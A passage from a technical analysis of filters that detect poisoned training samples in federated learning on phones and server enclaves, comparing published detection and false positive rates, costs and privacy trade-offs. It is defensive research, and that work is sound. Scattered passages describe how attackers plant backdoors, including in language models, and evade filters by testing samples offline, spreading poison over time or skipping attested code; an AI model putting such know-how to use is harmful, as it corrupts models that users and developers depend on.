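The average phone loses about 25 clean photos, although 999 phones in 1,000 never held any poison. With a poisoning rate r, a detection rate D and a false positive rate F,

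precision = rD / (rD + (1 − r)F)

Precision is 50% when F equals rD / (1 − r). In the large example, that is 0.0001 × 0.95 / 0.9999, or about 0.0095%. The filter would then remove 47,500 clean photos, about one for every 21 phones. Raising the detection rate hardly helps. With a false positive rate of 5%, even a filter that caught every poisoned photo would remove 500 clean photos for each poisoned one.

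Yuan and colleagues' activation-gradient filter had an average false positive rate of 0.17%, one of the lowest published. If it performed equally well on the million phones, it would still remove about 18 clean photos for each poisoned one.

A defender can improve these odds by first working out which label the attacker chose. If all 100 poisoned photos in the small example are in a landscapes album of 2,500, filtering only that album removes 120 clean photos instead of 495, and precision rises to 44%. But if the defender picks the wrong album, all the poisoned photos stay. Yuan and colleagues tested this step on 120 backdoored models and found that SCAn, the filter that compares classes, identified the target class less than 20% of the time when 1% of the data was poisoned.

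### What a missed sample costs

In the large example, the filter misses 2,500 poisoned photos, ten times the 250 documents that were enough to backdoor language models of every size tested. If 250 photos were also enough here, the filter would have to catch more than 99.5% of the poisoned photos.

A backdoor often needs a minimum number of samples, so catching more of them may achieve almost nothing until the number left falls below that minimum. This effect is visible in the experiments of Qi and colleagues, who retrained a model from scratch on what each filter left. The table includes a frequency filter, which scans the pictures themselves for unnatural patterns:

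| Attack and dataset | Filter | Poison removed | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive patch, CIFAR-10 | Frequency | 65.3% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Adaptive patch, CIFAR-10 | SPECTRE | 77.8% | 100% | 1.1% |
| Different trigger in each picture, CIFAR-10 | Frequency | 80.3% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Blended, CIFAR-10 | Frequency | 90.7% | 93.5% | 33.7% |
| Blended, CIFAR-10 | Spectral signatures | 91.8% | 93.5% | 7.3% |
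| Blended, traffic signs | Spectral signatures | 93.7% | 98.2% | 72.9% |
| Blended, traffic signs | Activation clustering | 95.6% | 98.2% | 71.8% |
| Blended, traffic signs | SPECTRE | 98.7% | 98.2% | 14.6% |

Removing 65% of the adaptive patches had almost no effect, but removing 78% stopped the attack. The blended trigger on traffic signs still worked most of the time after a filter removed more than 90% of the poisoned samples. A filter that detects 95% of poisoned samples can therefore stop one attack completely and barely weaken another.

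The number of missed samples may not explain all of these differences. Two filters that catch the same share of poisoned pictures can miss different ones, and some poisoned pictures strengthen the backdoor more than others. The figures are also averages of only three runs, and in some cases the results varied widely between runs.

*BackdoorBench* found that attacks usually became more successful against filtering defences as the poisoning rate rose from 0.1% to 10%. It attributes this to the filters missing more poisoned samples.

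### What a lost clean photo costs

Qi and colleagues also ran the filters on datasets without poison. Everything a filter removed was then a mistake, and the drop in accuracy shows what the mistakes cost:

| Filter | CIFAR-10 removed | Accuracy afterwards | Traffic signs removed | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 94.1% | 0% | 97.0% |
| Frequency | 0.8% | 93.7% | 34.4% | 95.7% |
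| Confusion training | 2.2% | 92.2% | 3.3% | 96.3% |
| SCAn | 2.4% | 92.8% | 2.1% | 96.5% |
| Activation clustering | 3.5% | 91.6% | 7.1% | 95.3% |
| SPECTRE | 7.5% | 92.0% | 3.1% | 95.9% |
| STRIP | 10.3% | 92.8% | 11.0% | 96.2% |
| Spectral signatures | 15.0% | 91.3% | 39.1% | 94.8% |

These losses look larger when measured by the increase in mistakes. Filtering with spectral signatures raised the error rate on traffic signs from 3.0% to 5.2%, so the model made about 70% more mistakes. In percentage points, the losses look small, even when a filter discarded more than a third of the data.

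The number of pictures a filter removes is a poor predictor of how much accuracy the model loses. Activation clustering removed 3.5% of CIFAR-10 and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, while STRIP removed 10.3% and lowered it by 1.3 points. On traffic signs, activation clustering lowered accuracy more by removing 7% of the pictures than the frequency filter did by removing 34%.

This is probably because activation clustering removes groups of similar pictures from within a class. If the 1,750 pictures it removed from CIFAR-10 had all come from one class, that class would have lost 35% of its pictures, perhaps including nearly all of one kind. Removing the same number at random would take about 3.5% of every class and leave many similar pictures in the data.

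Qi and colleagues didn't compare the filters with random removal, but a developer can do so by training one model on the filtered data and another on data with the same number of samples removed at random. The difference in accuracy is the loss caused by the filter's selection of samples.

Confusion training reduced accuracy only slightly even when it discarded about a fifth of CIFAR-10, so Qi and colleagues suggest that larger datasets might tolerate a high false positive rate. They also cite research on dataset pruning, which discards much of a dataset with little loss of accuracy. That may hold for average accuracy, but a larger dataset doesn't make it safer to discard photos from a category that has only 40.

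### Comparing the two costs

*BackdoorBench* combines both effects of a defence in one score:

score = (drop in attack success rate − drop in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

The score treats an increase in attack success or clean accuracy as a drop of zero. A defence that lowers attack success from 100% to 50% without reducing clean accuracy scores 0.75. One that stops the attack completely but lowers clean accuracy from 92% to 42% also scores 0.75, although it would make a photo app useless. A developer needs to weight attack success and lost accuracy to suit the product.

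If a missed poisoned sample costs M, a lost clean one costs C, and a sample is poisoned with probability p, removing it is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × C

With M = 500 × C, the filter should remove any sample that has more than a 0.2% chance of being poisoned. This rule applies to each sample, so the average over all removed samples can be misleading. Suppose that in the large example, a looser threshold catches 90% of the poisoned photos and removes 0.5% of the clean ones. Tightening it to the original 95% and 5% catches 2,500 more poisoned photos and removes another 22.5 million clean ones. That is about 9,000 clean photos lost for each additional poisoned one caught, compared with an average of 526 over all the photos removed at the original threshold.

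The harm M from missing a poisoned sample isn't really constant, because a miss matters most when the number of poisoned samples left is close to the number the backdoor needs. It is therefore more practical to estimate the number needed first, with a wide safety margin, and then find the threshold that leaves fewer poisoned samples than that and discards the least clean data. If the model keeps training on new photos, poisoned samples that get through later also count toward the total.

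### Whose data are lost

The overall false positive rate doesn't show how unevenly a filter removes clean data across users. If 2% of users take unusual photos, and a filter removes half of their clean photos but only 4% of everyone else's, the overall rate is still only about 5%.

Filters are likely to remove clean data somewhat unevenly. They look for samples that differ from others with the same label or are hard for the model to learn, and clean but unusual samples often meet both criteria. For example, the model had misclassified many of the clean pictures that Telltale removed. A sentence in a minority dialect may contain words to which a general language model assigns a low probability, and ONION identifies triggers by looking for such words.

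There is little direct evidence about which clean samples filters remove. The main comparisons of filters report one false positive rate for a whole dataset without breaking it down by class, and they don't cover dialects or individual users.

The closest evidence is about rare classes. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) shrank nine of the ten classes in several image datasets. The attacker relabelled pictures from the small classes as the large one. On handwritten digits, the backdoor became more successful as the difference in class size grew, even though the number of poisoned pictures stayed the same.

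The filters also got worse as class sizes became more unequal. SCALE-UP wrongly removed 17.5% of the clean digits when the large class had twice as many digits as each small one, and 84.3% when it had 100 times as many. On CIFAR-10, confusion training's detection rate, averaged over ten attacks, fell from 75% to 4%. Lin and colleagues explain that many filters rely on statistics about whole classes, which are dominated by the large classes and unreliable for small ones.

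A backdoor on rare inputs makes the problem worse. Suppose an attacker labels ferry tickets as landscapes, while a few honest users keep their ferry tickets with their holiday landscapes. Both groups supply the same pictures with the same labels, so a filter that uses only pictures and labels can't distinguish them. If it removes 90% of the attacker's tickets, it also removes 90% of the honest ones.

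Losing clean data can even help the attacker. Other honest users file their ferry tickets under documents, and the model learns the right answer mainly from those tickets. A filter that flags every ferry ticket removes these too, leaving fewer correct examples to counteract any poisoned tickets that survive.

A defender can set a separate threshold for each class or group of users, but this requires trusted samples from each, which are hard to get for the groups that need them. A defender can also limit the share of any one person's data that the filter removes. With a 5% limit, a person with 500 photos would lose at most 25, but a phone with 50 poisoned photos among its 500 would keep at least 25 of the poisoned ones.

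Information about where samples came from can help separate some cases that can't be told apart from the pictures alone. If the same ferry ticket reaches 500 phones in one week, that looks like an attack, or at least like one picture that people are forwarding. Different tickets that accumulate over months suggest commuters. To use this information on its servers, a company may need data that the privacy design is supposed to hide.

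### Choosing a threshold when the poisoning rate is unknown

Spectral signatures use the simplest rule, removing a number of samples based on a guess at the poisoning rate. In Yuan and colleagues' test with a blended trigger, the filter removed about 1,420 pictures, of which about 1,400 were poisoned. The ranking was almost perfect, but the dataset contained 5,000 poisoned pictures, so the filter caught only 28% of them. With Qi and colleagues' settings, the same filter removed too much, discarding 15% of CIFAR-10 when none of it was poisoned.

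A second rule uses trusted clean samples to set the threshold. Lin and colleagues' filter, RPP, adds random noise to each picture and measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change. As with STRIP, a stable prediction is suspicious. RPP also calculates this score for n trusted pictures, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and places the threshold at position

⌈α(n + 1)⌉

where α is roughly the false positive rate the defender will accept. With α = 5% and n = 100, the threshold is the sixth-lowest score. If the trusted pictures come from the same source as the clean training pictures, a clean picture should fall at or below it with a probability of at most α + 1/(n + 1), or about 6%.

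The measured rates on four datasets ranged from 1.2% to 31.2%. An unlucky choice of 100 trusted pictures can explain a few points of the excess over the promised rate, but hardly 25. One possible reason for the rest is that the model has trained on the suspect pictures and not on the trusted ones, so its predictions are more stable for suspect pictures, even the clean ones. A developer should check the promised rate on clean data that went through the same training.

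Very low false positive rates also require many trusted samples. If a filter removes only samples that score lower than all n trusted ones, its expected false positive rate is 1/(n + 1). Reaching the 0.0095% rate needed in the large example would take about 10,500 trusted photos. These would have to resemble the photos users take, including the unusual ones, and photos taken by the company's staff probably wouldn't.

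Some filters depend less on a close match between the trusted data and the training data. Yuan and colleagues' method kept a high detection rate when its ten trusted pictures per class came from a different collection with the same ten classes. In another test, they varied the removal threshold from 0.01 to 0.1. Detection was unstable at the lowest values, then settled at 100%, while false positives stayed low throughout. A wide range of workable thresholds makes a filter easier to use on new data.

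A third rule removes samples only when the evidence of poisoning is strong. SCAn and the activation-gradient filter first test whether a class looks unusual, and remove nothing from it if it doesn't. This suits phone data, most of which is probably clean. SCAn removed only 2.4% of the clean CIFAR-10 set. But the rule can miss small attacks, because they can leave only weak evidence. Yuan and colleagues found that SCAn and activation clustering detected almost nothing at a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

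### Published detection and false positive rates

Three comparisons tested overlapping sets of filters on CIFAR-10. Qi and colleagues used about the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still worked. Yuan and colleagues followed the attack settings of *BackdoorBench* and mostly poisoned 10% of the data. Lin and colleagues used unequal classes. Each cell gives the detection rate and then the false positive rate, averaged over the attacks in that comparison:

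| Filter | Little poison, 11 attacks | Mostly 10% poison, 12 attacks | Largest class 2 times the smallest, 10 attacks | Largest class 100 times the smallest, 10 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 41% / 3.7% | 7% / 1.9% | 37% / 18.4% | 15% / 2.3% |
| Spectral signatures | 63% / 12.7% | 11% / 2.6% | 43% / 6.5% | 24% / 7.6% |
| SPECTRE | 95% / 5.6% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
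| SCAn | 70% / 1.0% | 73% / 0.6% | not tested | not tested |
| STRIP | 58% / 10.0% | 51% / 10.7% | 51% / 20.4% | 24% / 21.0% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | not tested as a filter | 43% / 7.1% | 21% / 3.3% | 1% / 1.2% |
| ASSET | not tested | 20% / 34.6% | 62% / 26.0% | 8% / 6.1% |
| Confusion training | 99% / 1.4% | not tested | 75% / 13.3% | 4% / 6.5% |
| Activation gradients | not tested | 97% / 0.2% | not tested | not tested |
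| RPP | not tested | not tested | 91% / 10.8% | 71% / 13.2% |

In each comparison, the best filter was the one proposed in the same paper, and nobody tested confusion training, activation gradients and RPP side by side. Confusion training did much worse in Lin and colleagues' tests than in its inventors' tests, even when the classes were only mildly unequal. Unequal classes, different attacks and less careful tuning could all have contributed.

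The averages also hide contradictory results. Against the ordinary patch, activation clustering found 100% of the poisoned samples in Qi and colleagues' test, 56% in Lin and colleagues' milder setting and none in Yuan and colleagues'. The high poisoning rate may explain the last result, as Yuan and colleagues also suspect. When 10% of a ten-class dataset is poisoned and all the poisoned samples have the same label, they make up about half the samples with that label. Activation clustering often identifies poisoned samples by their smaller cluster, but here the two clusters were about the same size.

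SCAn, by contrast, found all the samples with a source-specific trigger at 10% poison, but none of the poisoned samples in Qi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, which used little poison. People filtering phone data should give more weight to the tests with little poison, though even those used far more than the 0.01% in the large example.

Few of these filters come close to a false positive rate of 0.0095%, and the experiments are too small to show whether one does. On the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, that rate means wrongly flagging about five clean images. Even if a filter wrongly flags none, a tester needs about 31,500 clean samples to be 95% confident that its true rate is below 0.0095%.

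*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026), which looks for poisoned picture-caption pairs, avoids comparing thresholds by reporting the false positive rate at which a filter catches every poisoned pair. This makes filters comparable, but a single well-hidden sample can determine the result. For phone data, it would be more useful to fix the false positive rate at 0.01% and report how many poisoned samples the filter catches.

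Many papers on backdoor defences don't report how much harm the defence itself does. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 such papers. Only about 48% of those at AI conferences and 39% of those at security conferences reported accuracy on clean data, and most didn't discuss what the defence does when there is no attack.

The team then ran about 2,800 experiments of its own. Spectral signatures and SCALE-UP often preserved accuracy but left the backdoor working. On CIFAR-100, Meta-Sift, which searches a suspect dataset for a clean subset, stopped the clean-label attack Narcissus but reduced clean accuracy to below 10%. On the much larger ImageNet-1K, it lowered attack success to 1% or less and kept accuracy between 66% and 80%.

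### Alternatives to deletion

With false positive rates this high, it helps to reduce the harm from each mistake. The developer can reduce a suspect photo's weight in training, change its label, or use it without a label, instead of deleting it.

**Reducing the weight of suspect photos.** In the earlier calculation, 25 mislabelled receipts pushed the model weight linking the yellow square to "landscape" with a total force of 24.5. If each suspect photo counts for a tenth as much, the force falls to 2.45. Honest ferry tickets among the suspects keep some influence, which helps users with unusual photos. But a large network that trains until it fits every sample may still learn the trigger later. Reducing the weight is therefore safer with short training runs and few suspect samples.

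**Changing the label.** The developer can replace a suspect photo's label with the prediction of a model he trusts more. If that model recognises the receipt with the yellow square as a document, the poisoned photo becomes a cover sample and works against the backdoor. But if it mislabels an honest user's photo, relabelling can do more harm than deleting the photo, because the model being trained learns the false label. Relabelling does not counter clean-label attacks.

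A defender can remove the labels of suspicious samples instead of deleting the samples. The model can learn what receipts and beaches look like from photos alone, then learn the album names from the samples the defender trusts. DBD, a method from 2022, first trains the model to extract features without any labels, and later keeps labels only for the half of the data it rates most credible. *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (2023) points out that DBD and a related method, ASD, have high false positive rates because they treat 50% of the data as poisoned. If only 5% is poisoned, they wrongly flag at least 47% of the clean samples. Deleting that many clean samples would badly damage the training set, but these methods remove only the labels.

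That 2023 paper proposes a more precise way to separate poisoned samples from clean ones. The method starts with a small group of suspected samples and refines it in stages. In the paper's tests, it found every poisoned sample in all but one attack, and its highest false positive rate was 0.42%. Against a patch attack, it made no errors even when 80% of the initially suspected samples were clean.

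Models trained without labels can also be poisoned. CTRL, one of the attacks in Yuan and colleagues' comparison, was designed for such models and uses correctly labelled pictures. Its trigger worked 98.8% of the time in their test, though that test used ordinary training.

A photo app could combine these options by deleting only the most suspicious photos and training on a wider group of suspicious photos without their labels. A keyboard model can only delete suspect phrases or give them less weight, because its labels are the words themselves. Removing a label would remove text, and changing one would mean training on a sentence that nobody wrote.

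## Running a filter where the data are: on the phone or in a server enclave

A filter has to read a sample before it can delete the sample, hide its label or reduce its weight. When the data come from phones, the service provider can't read them, so the filter has to run on the phone or inside a server enclave. The provider's ordinary servers can access at most the sum of many model updates.

| Place | Samples the filter can read | Main cost | Who can switch it off |
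|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Those on that phone | Time, memory and battery | Anyone who controls the phone's software |
| Server enclave | Those from every phone that uploaded | Server time, and limits on what may leave the enclave | The provider, but only by publishing a different program |
| Server that sees only sums | None | Small | The provider |

A server that sees only sums can't remove a poisoned photo, but it can collect warnings. Phones could report how many photos they removed from each album, and secure aggregation could add up the reports. A sudden rise in removals from landscape albums would justify investigating, although malicious phones could send false counts. In *FIDELIS*, Carney, Dagher and colleagues (2025) instead propose that clients vote on one another's updates using a judge model built from clean public data. This method screens updates rather than samples, and it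 targets label flipping, not backdoors.

A filter on the phone protects against poisoned data planted on a phone the attacker doesn't control. If a stranger sends 25 poisoned pictures to such a phone, its software runs the filter and may remove them. But an attacker who controls a phone can skip the filter and report that it found nothing. A filter in a server enclave covers both cases, because the attacker's phone can only upload samples, and the filter examines those too.

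### Proving which code the phone ran

Remote attestation could make the filter harder to skip. Secure hardware in the phone signs a report about the running program, and the server checks the report before accepting the phone's update. According to *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025), the report typically contains a hash (a short fingerprint) of the code and a signature made with a key that the hardware's manufacturer endorses.

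Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, also check what the training program does while it runs. They built a prototype of their system, Sentinel, on Raspberry Pi computers with TrustZone, a secure area in Arm processors. A round works as follows:

1. The server sends the model and a fresh random number, so that the client can't reuse an old report.
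2. The client loads the training data and settings, such as the learning rate, and makes them read-only.
3. A recorder inside TrustZone logs the program's jumps and function calls, and how it uses the data, weights, gradients and loss.
4. The recorder signs the log together with the update and the random number.
5. The server compares the log with the expected behaviour and discards the update if they don't match.

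Sentinel has no sample filter, but a developer could add one to the attested program. A malicious client that skipped the filter would then be excluded from training.

Attestation still doesn't show that the data haven't been poisoned. *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning* (2025) describes attestation as proof of which code is running and what state it started in. Sentinel stops an attacker from changing the dataset after the program has loaded it, but he passes every check if he saves 25 false photos in the gallery beforehand. With the filter on his own phone, he can also test thousands of photos and keep the ones it accepts.

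Sentinel also doesn't directly defend against attacks through a sensor, such as the tone that fooled Ino and colleagues' fault detector. TrustZone can extend its protection to a device's peripherals, according to *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone* (2022). A camera protected this way might certify that a photo came through its lens. But it would also certify a photo of a printed picture, and it couldn't certify anything that arrived by message.

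Sentinel's server also receives each client's update in readable form, which conflicts with secure aggregation. In their 2024 review, Daly and colleagues call verifying the code on devices "possible but difficult". In the checks Google describes for its newer enclave system, phones verify the server's software instead.

### Too few samples on one client

Even an honest client may hold too few samples for a filter to work. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence. Its filter, GraCeFul, is designed for a defender who has the whole dataset. For each sample, GraCeFul calculates the gradient of the language model's output layer and applies a cosine transform, which splits the numbers into slow and fast variations. It keeps the slowest 1/64 of the components, compresses them to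 32 numbers per sample, divides the samples into two groups and discards the smaller one.

For a list of N numbers x₀, x₁, …, component k of the transform is

αₖ × Σ xₙ cos((2n + 1)kπ / 2N)

where α₀ = √(1/N) and every other αₖ = √(2/N). The numbers 5 and 3 become (5 + 3)/√2 = 5.66 and (5 − 3)/√2 = 1.41. A gradient is a matrix, so the filter applies the transform along both its rows and its columns. Wu and colleagues expect poisoned samples to stand out in the slow components because a backdoor maps many different inputs to one output, a simple pattern that models learn quickly.

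*ProtegoFed* (2026) tested what happens when each client runs GraCeFul alone. It divided each of four question-answering datasets among 25 clients and poisoned 10% of every client's samples. Three of the datasets had 5,000 training samples, which left each client with 200, of which 20 were poisoned. In the table, the trigger is a rare word. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the share of clean samples lost:

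| Dataset | GraCeFul, all data in one place | GraCeFul, on each client | ProtegoFed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 87.4% / 0% | 67.7% / 28% | 100% / 0% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% / 0% | 100% / 1.3% | 100% / 0.5% |
| CoQA | 100% / 0% | 88.0% / 13% | 100% / 0% |
| NQ | 99.4% / 0% | 95.6% / 2.7% | 100% / 0.4% |

The first column of results comes from Wu and colleagues' own tests, also with 10% poison. Neither paper reports the clean samples lost. The figures here are arithmetic from the published detection rate D and F1 score, with r as the poisoning rate:

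clean share lost = r / (1 − r) × (2D / F1 − D − 1)

On WebQA, GraCeFul's F1 score on separate clients was 32.5%, so the share of clean samples it wrongly discarded is 0.111 × (4.17 − 0.68 − 1), or about 28%. This calculation is valid only if the published scores pool the counts from all clients. If they average each client's score instead, the true share could differ.

CUBE, a filter that groups samples by the model's internal features, found every poisoned sample when Wu and colleagues ran it on four whole datasets. It found none when each client ran it alone on its own part of those datasets, with the same trigger. CUBE trains an extra model on the data it has, and a client's 200 samples are very few for that.

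The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, though. When *ProtegoFed* divided WebQA among ten clients instead of 25, each had two and a half times as many samples, yet GraCeFul's detection rate with the rare-word trigger was only 48.8% on Llama and 65.9% on the related model Vicuna.

GraCeFul also has a flaw that would matter more on phones than it did in these tests. It always discards the smaller of two groups, even if the data contain no poison. If one phone in a thousand holds planted samples, the filter would still discard clean data on the other 999.

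### Comparing notes through the server

ProtegoFed lets clients correct their local results with information from the others, without exchanging samples. Its inventors designed it for organisations that fine-tune language models together and tested it on such models, not on phones. The clients train with LoRA, a method that freezes the original model and trains small matrices added to it. The filter runs once, before training starts:

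1. Each client calculates the gradient of every sample separately, using one small LoRA matrix in the model's last layer, and applies the cosine transform.
2. It compresses each result to two numbers and groups the samples with two clustering methods. It keeps the grouping with the higher silhouette score, which measures how well the groups separate.
3. If both scores are low (one below 0.2 and the other below 0.4), the client treats all its samples as clean.
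4. The client averages the uncompressed gradients in its largest group and sends this average, the centroid, to the server. It can't send the compressed version because each client compresses its data differently.
5. The server groups the centroids, averages those in the largest group and sends this global centroid to every client.
6. Each client adds the global centroid to its data as if it were another sample, and groups everything again. It keeps the samples that end up in the same group as the global centroid and removes the rest.

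In a toy version, each gradient is one number, near 0 for clean samples and near 10 for poisoned ones. Four clients hold mostly clean data and send centroids of 0.1, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. The fifth has 60 poisoned samples and 40 clean ones, so it sends the centroid of the larger, poisoned group, 10.1. Without the server, it would delete its 40 clean samples and keep the poisoned ones. The server finds that four centroids are close together and returns their average, 0.1. That average is close to the fifth client's clean samples, so the client keeps those and deletes the other 60.

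The cosine transform probably adds little to ProtegoFed. It preserves the distances between samples, so it can change the groups only if the filter discards some components. For example, it turns 5 and 3 into 5.66 and 1.41, and the squares of either pair add up to 34. GraCeFul discards 63 out of 64 components, but ProtegoFed's formulas keep them all. ProtegoFed's advantage more likely comes from the choice of layer, the two clustering methods and the exchange of centroids. On WebQA, it found all the poisoned samples using the last layer but only 28% using the first.

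Across four datasets and four kinds of trigger, ProtegoFed found 92% to 100% of the poisoned samples, and the attack success rate after training was zero in all 16 cases. The 92% figure is for WebQA with a trigger that combines several words, though the paper's text gives 99.1% for the same case. By the formula above, the filter discarded about 3% of the clean samples in that case, and about 1% on NQ when the trigger was an inserted sentence.

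The losses were larger with some models. With Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest one tested, the filter discarded about 9% of the clean samples. That model still has at least 100 times as many parameters as a typical keyboard model, so the results don't show how the method would work on one. When the data contained no poison, the filter lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points.

### Uneven data and dishonest centroids

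The share of poisoned samples usually differs from client to client. When *ProtegoFed* varied this share at random between 0 and 40%, its filter still found at least 98% of the poisoned samples, while GraCeFul's detection rate ranged from 34% to 97%. When the average share was 20%, ProtegoFed's filter also wrongly removed up to about 10% of the clean samples. In a harder test, where poisoned samples could make up most of some clients' data, its detection rate averaged 99.4%. Without the exchange of centroids, the rate was about 50%.

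The method worked even when most clients held mostly poisoned data, provided that the poison differed between groups of clients. In this test, 40% of the clients had 10% of their samples poisoned. The rest were split into two equal groups with 70% of their samples poisoned, and each group had its own trigger and target. The clean centroids still formed the largest group, and the filter found 98.8% of the poisoned samples. If one attacker's samples dominated most clients, the server would choose the wrong centroid, and honest clients would delete their clean data.

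These tests varied the amount of poison, but phones also differ in their clean data. One owner may photograph mostly beaches and another mostly invoices, or two people may type in different languages. Their clean centroids could then be far apart, and the server might take the largest community of users as the standard for everyone. As a result, the filter could discard much of the data on a phone whose collection is clean but unusual. *ProtegoFed* doesn't describe a test of this.

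Malicious clients can also lie about their centroids. In another experiment, they skipped the filter, trained on poisoned data and sent the server the average of their poisoned samples. When 40% of clients did this, the honest ones still found 99.5% of their own poisoned samples, but the attack success rate on the shared model was 40.3% because the malicious clients' updates carried the backdoor. Adding FreqFed, a defence that screens updates, lowered the rate to zero. FreqFed alone had left the backdoor working 98% of the time on WebQA when all the clients were honest but held planted samples. A system that faces both malicious clients and planted samples therefore needs both the filter and a defence that screens updates.

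Evading ProtegoFed by changing only the poisoned samples looked harder. In the paper's one attempt, the samples paired the same trigger with four different outputs to make the backdoor more complex. The detection rate fell to 62%, but this backdoor worked only 0.75% of the time even without a filter. A more skilful attacker might find a better compromise between avoiding detection and keeping the backdoor working.

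Sending centroids also weakens privacy. A centroid is an average gradient for one layer, and the server can reverse the cosine transform to recover it. Although the centroid doesn't match any single sample, as the paper points out, it reveals much the same information as an unprotected update for that layer, which secure aggregation is meant to hide. Phones could avoid this by sending their centroids to an enclave that returns only the global centroid, but a formal privacy guarantee would still require noise.

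### Samples that keep arriving

ProtegoFed filters the data once, but a phone receives new photos and text every day. A client that joins late can use the existing global centroid, and the paper reports that each of the two remaining steps takes less than half a second. The paper doesn't cover new samples that arrive on a client after its data have been filtered.

Gradients depend on the model's current parameters, so a centroid calculated before training gradually stops matching newer gradients. The phone could keep a copy of the starting model for filtering, or the server could collect new centroids from time to time. A single new photo can't form a group. The phone could hold new photos back until it has enough to compare, but collecting 200 at five a day would take 40 days. An attacker who sends one picture a month might never produce a visible group on any phone.

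An enclave gets samples in large batches, which makes them easier to group, but it can't keep them indefinitely. In the example from Daly and colleagues, the decryption keys last 30 days. If training takes three weeks, as it did for their English model, at most nine days would remain for filtering and any collection not included in the three weeks. Once the keys expire, the program can't compare old uploads with new ones, which helps an attacker who spreads his samples over several months.

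### What a phone can afford

ProtegoFed's first grouping took 12.43 seconds, the server's part 0.07 seconds and the correction 0.39 seconds. Together, these steps took about 1% of the time for 100 rounds of training. The paper argues that the filter needs no more graphics memory than training does, but it didn't measure this or battery use.

The 1% wouldn't apply to phones, because these clients took part in every round. In Google's older system, a phone joined at most eight of the first 5,000 rounds for one English model. The filter calculates a separate gradient for every sample, which takes at least as much work as one training pass over the data. That would add at least an eighth to the computation for a phone that makes one pass in each of eight rounds, and at least double it for a phone that trains only once.

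Longer jobs also fail more often. When Google trained its Japanese keyboard model the old way, 15 million phones received work at least once, and 6.5 million of them (43%) never finished any, for reasons such as the owner unplugging the phone. A slow filter would add more phones to that group, probably older ones first. To avoid this, the app could do the local part of the filtering on an earlier night, since the phone needs no contact with the server until it sends its centroid. Phones train only while charging, so filtering wouldn't drain the battery during the day, but it would still cause heat and wear.

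The memory a filter needs depends strongly on what it stores for each sample. GraCeFul's output-layer gradient for Llama-2-7B has 131 million numbers, which take up 524 MB per sample at four bytes each. GraCeFul discards most of the components, which reduces this to 8.2 MB, but a phone would still have to store about 4 GB for 500 samples. Wu and colleagues list memory as a limitation of GraCeFul. ProtegoFed uses a LoRA matrix with 16,384 numbers, which comes to 33 MB for 500 samples.

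The next table estimates the work that other filters would need for 500 photos. These are judgements from the amount of computation, not measurements on phones:

| Filter | Work for 500 photos | Suitable for a phone? |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering, spectral signatures | 500 predictions | Yes, if each album has enough photos |
| SCALE-UP | A few thousand predictions | Yes |
| STRIP with 100 mixtures per photo | 50,000 predictions | Perhaps overnight, with a small model |
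| Confusion training | Several training runs, plus 250 to 2,000 trusted photos | Probably too heavy |
| Telltale | 120 or more passes over the same photos | Too heavy |
| GraCeFul or GradSentry with a 7-billion-parameter model | Gradients from a model of about 14 GB | Too heavy |
| Strongest feature | 100,000 trained models | Impossible |

A different problem with the filters in the first three rows is that they look for a trigger the model has already learned. A phone can run them on the shared model it receives, but they will find little until poison from other phones has put the backdoor into that model, so they are better at limiting an attack than at preventing one. Training a separate model on the phone's own 500 photos would avoid waiting for the shared model to be poisoned, but it would take longer, and the separate model might learn the trigger poorly.

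### What an enclave could do

Google's enclave system gathers all the samples before training, so an approved program could filter them. This is an inference from the design, since Daly and colleagues don't discuss filtering. Their paper mentions poisoning only when it describes OpenFL, an Intel system that uses enclaves on the clients to check which code produced an update.

The program could train a temporary model on all the uploads, including the poisoned ones, and use it to find the trigger. It could then delete that model and train the final one on the remaining samples. The phones would do none of this work, and no backdoored model would leave the enclave. The program can also load information from the provider while it runs, such as trusted photos or a threshold.

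Pooling data in the enclave helps most when the attacker spreads poisoned samples across many phones. If 250 phones each hold one poisoned photo, a filter on any single phone has no group to find, but a filter in the enclave can find 250 photos with the same trigger. It could count how many users hold nearly identical pictures or phrases and limit how much each picture or phrase influences the model. An attacker could respond by varying the pictures, and the limit would also reduce the influence of popular jokes and song lyrics, because many users have them.

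Pooling can make poison harder to detect when it is concentrated on a few phones. In the earlier example, 25 poisoned photos made up 20% of one phone's landscapes album. Among 100 million landscapes from a million phones, the same 25 make up 0.000025%, far too few for a filter such as spectral signatures to detect. This problem doesn't appear in *ProtegoFed*'s comparison of pooled and separate data, because every client had the same share of poison. An enclave program should therefore examine each user's samples separately before it compares users.

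Computing power is also limited. Google's system has so far trained models of up to 10 million parameters, on as few as 14 machines in the reported experiments, and much larger models may need graphics processors. Training one temporary model of 10 million parameters would roughly double the work, which seems feasible, but training 100,000 of them would not be.

### Limits on what the enclave may reveal

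A filter that compares users can break the differential privacy guarantee. The standard calculation assumes that adding one person's upload changes the training by at most that person's clipped contribution. Suppose the filter deletes any group of 500 or more nearly identical photos, and 499 people have uploaded one each. If one more person uploads the same photo, the filter deletes all 500. The final model could then change by much more than the calculation allows, and the published ε would be wrong. An attacker could also get honest users' photos deleted by uploading many similar ones.

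The guarantee holds if the filter judges each user's samples separately by fixed rules. Daly and colleagues say that the provider can keep this kind of processing secret without weakening the guarantee, apart from leaks through side channels such as timing. Secrecy would help because the main program is public, and attackers could otherwise test their samples against the filter on their own computers.

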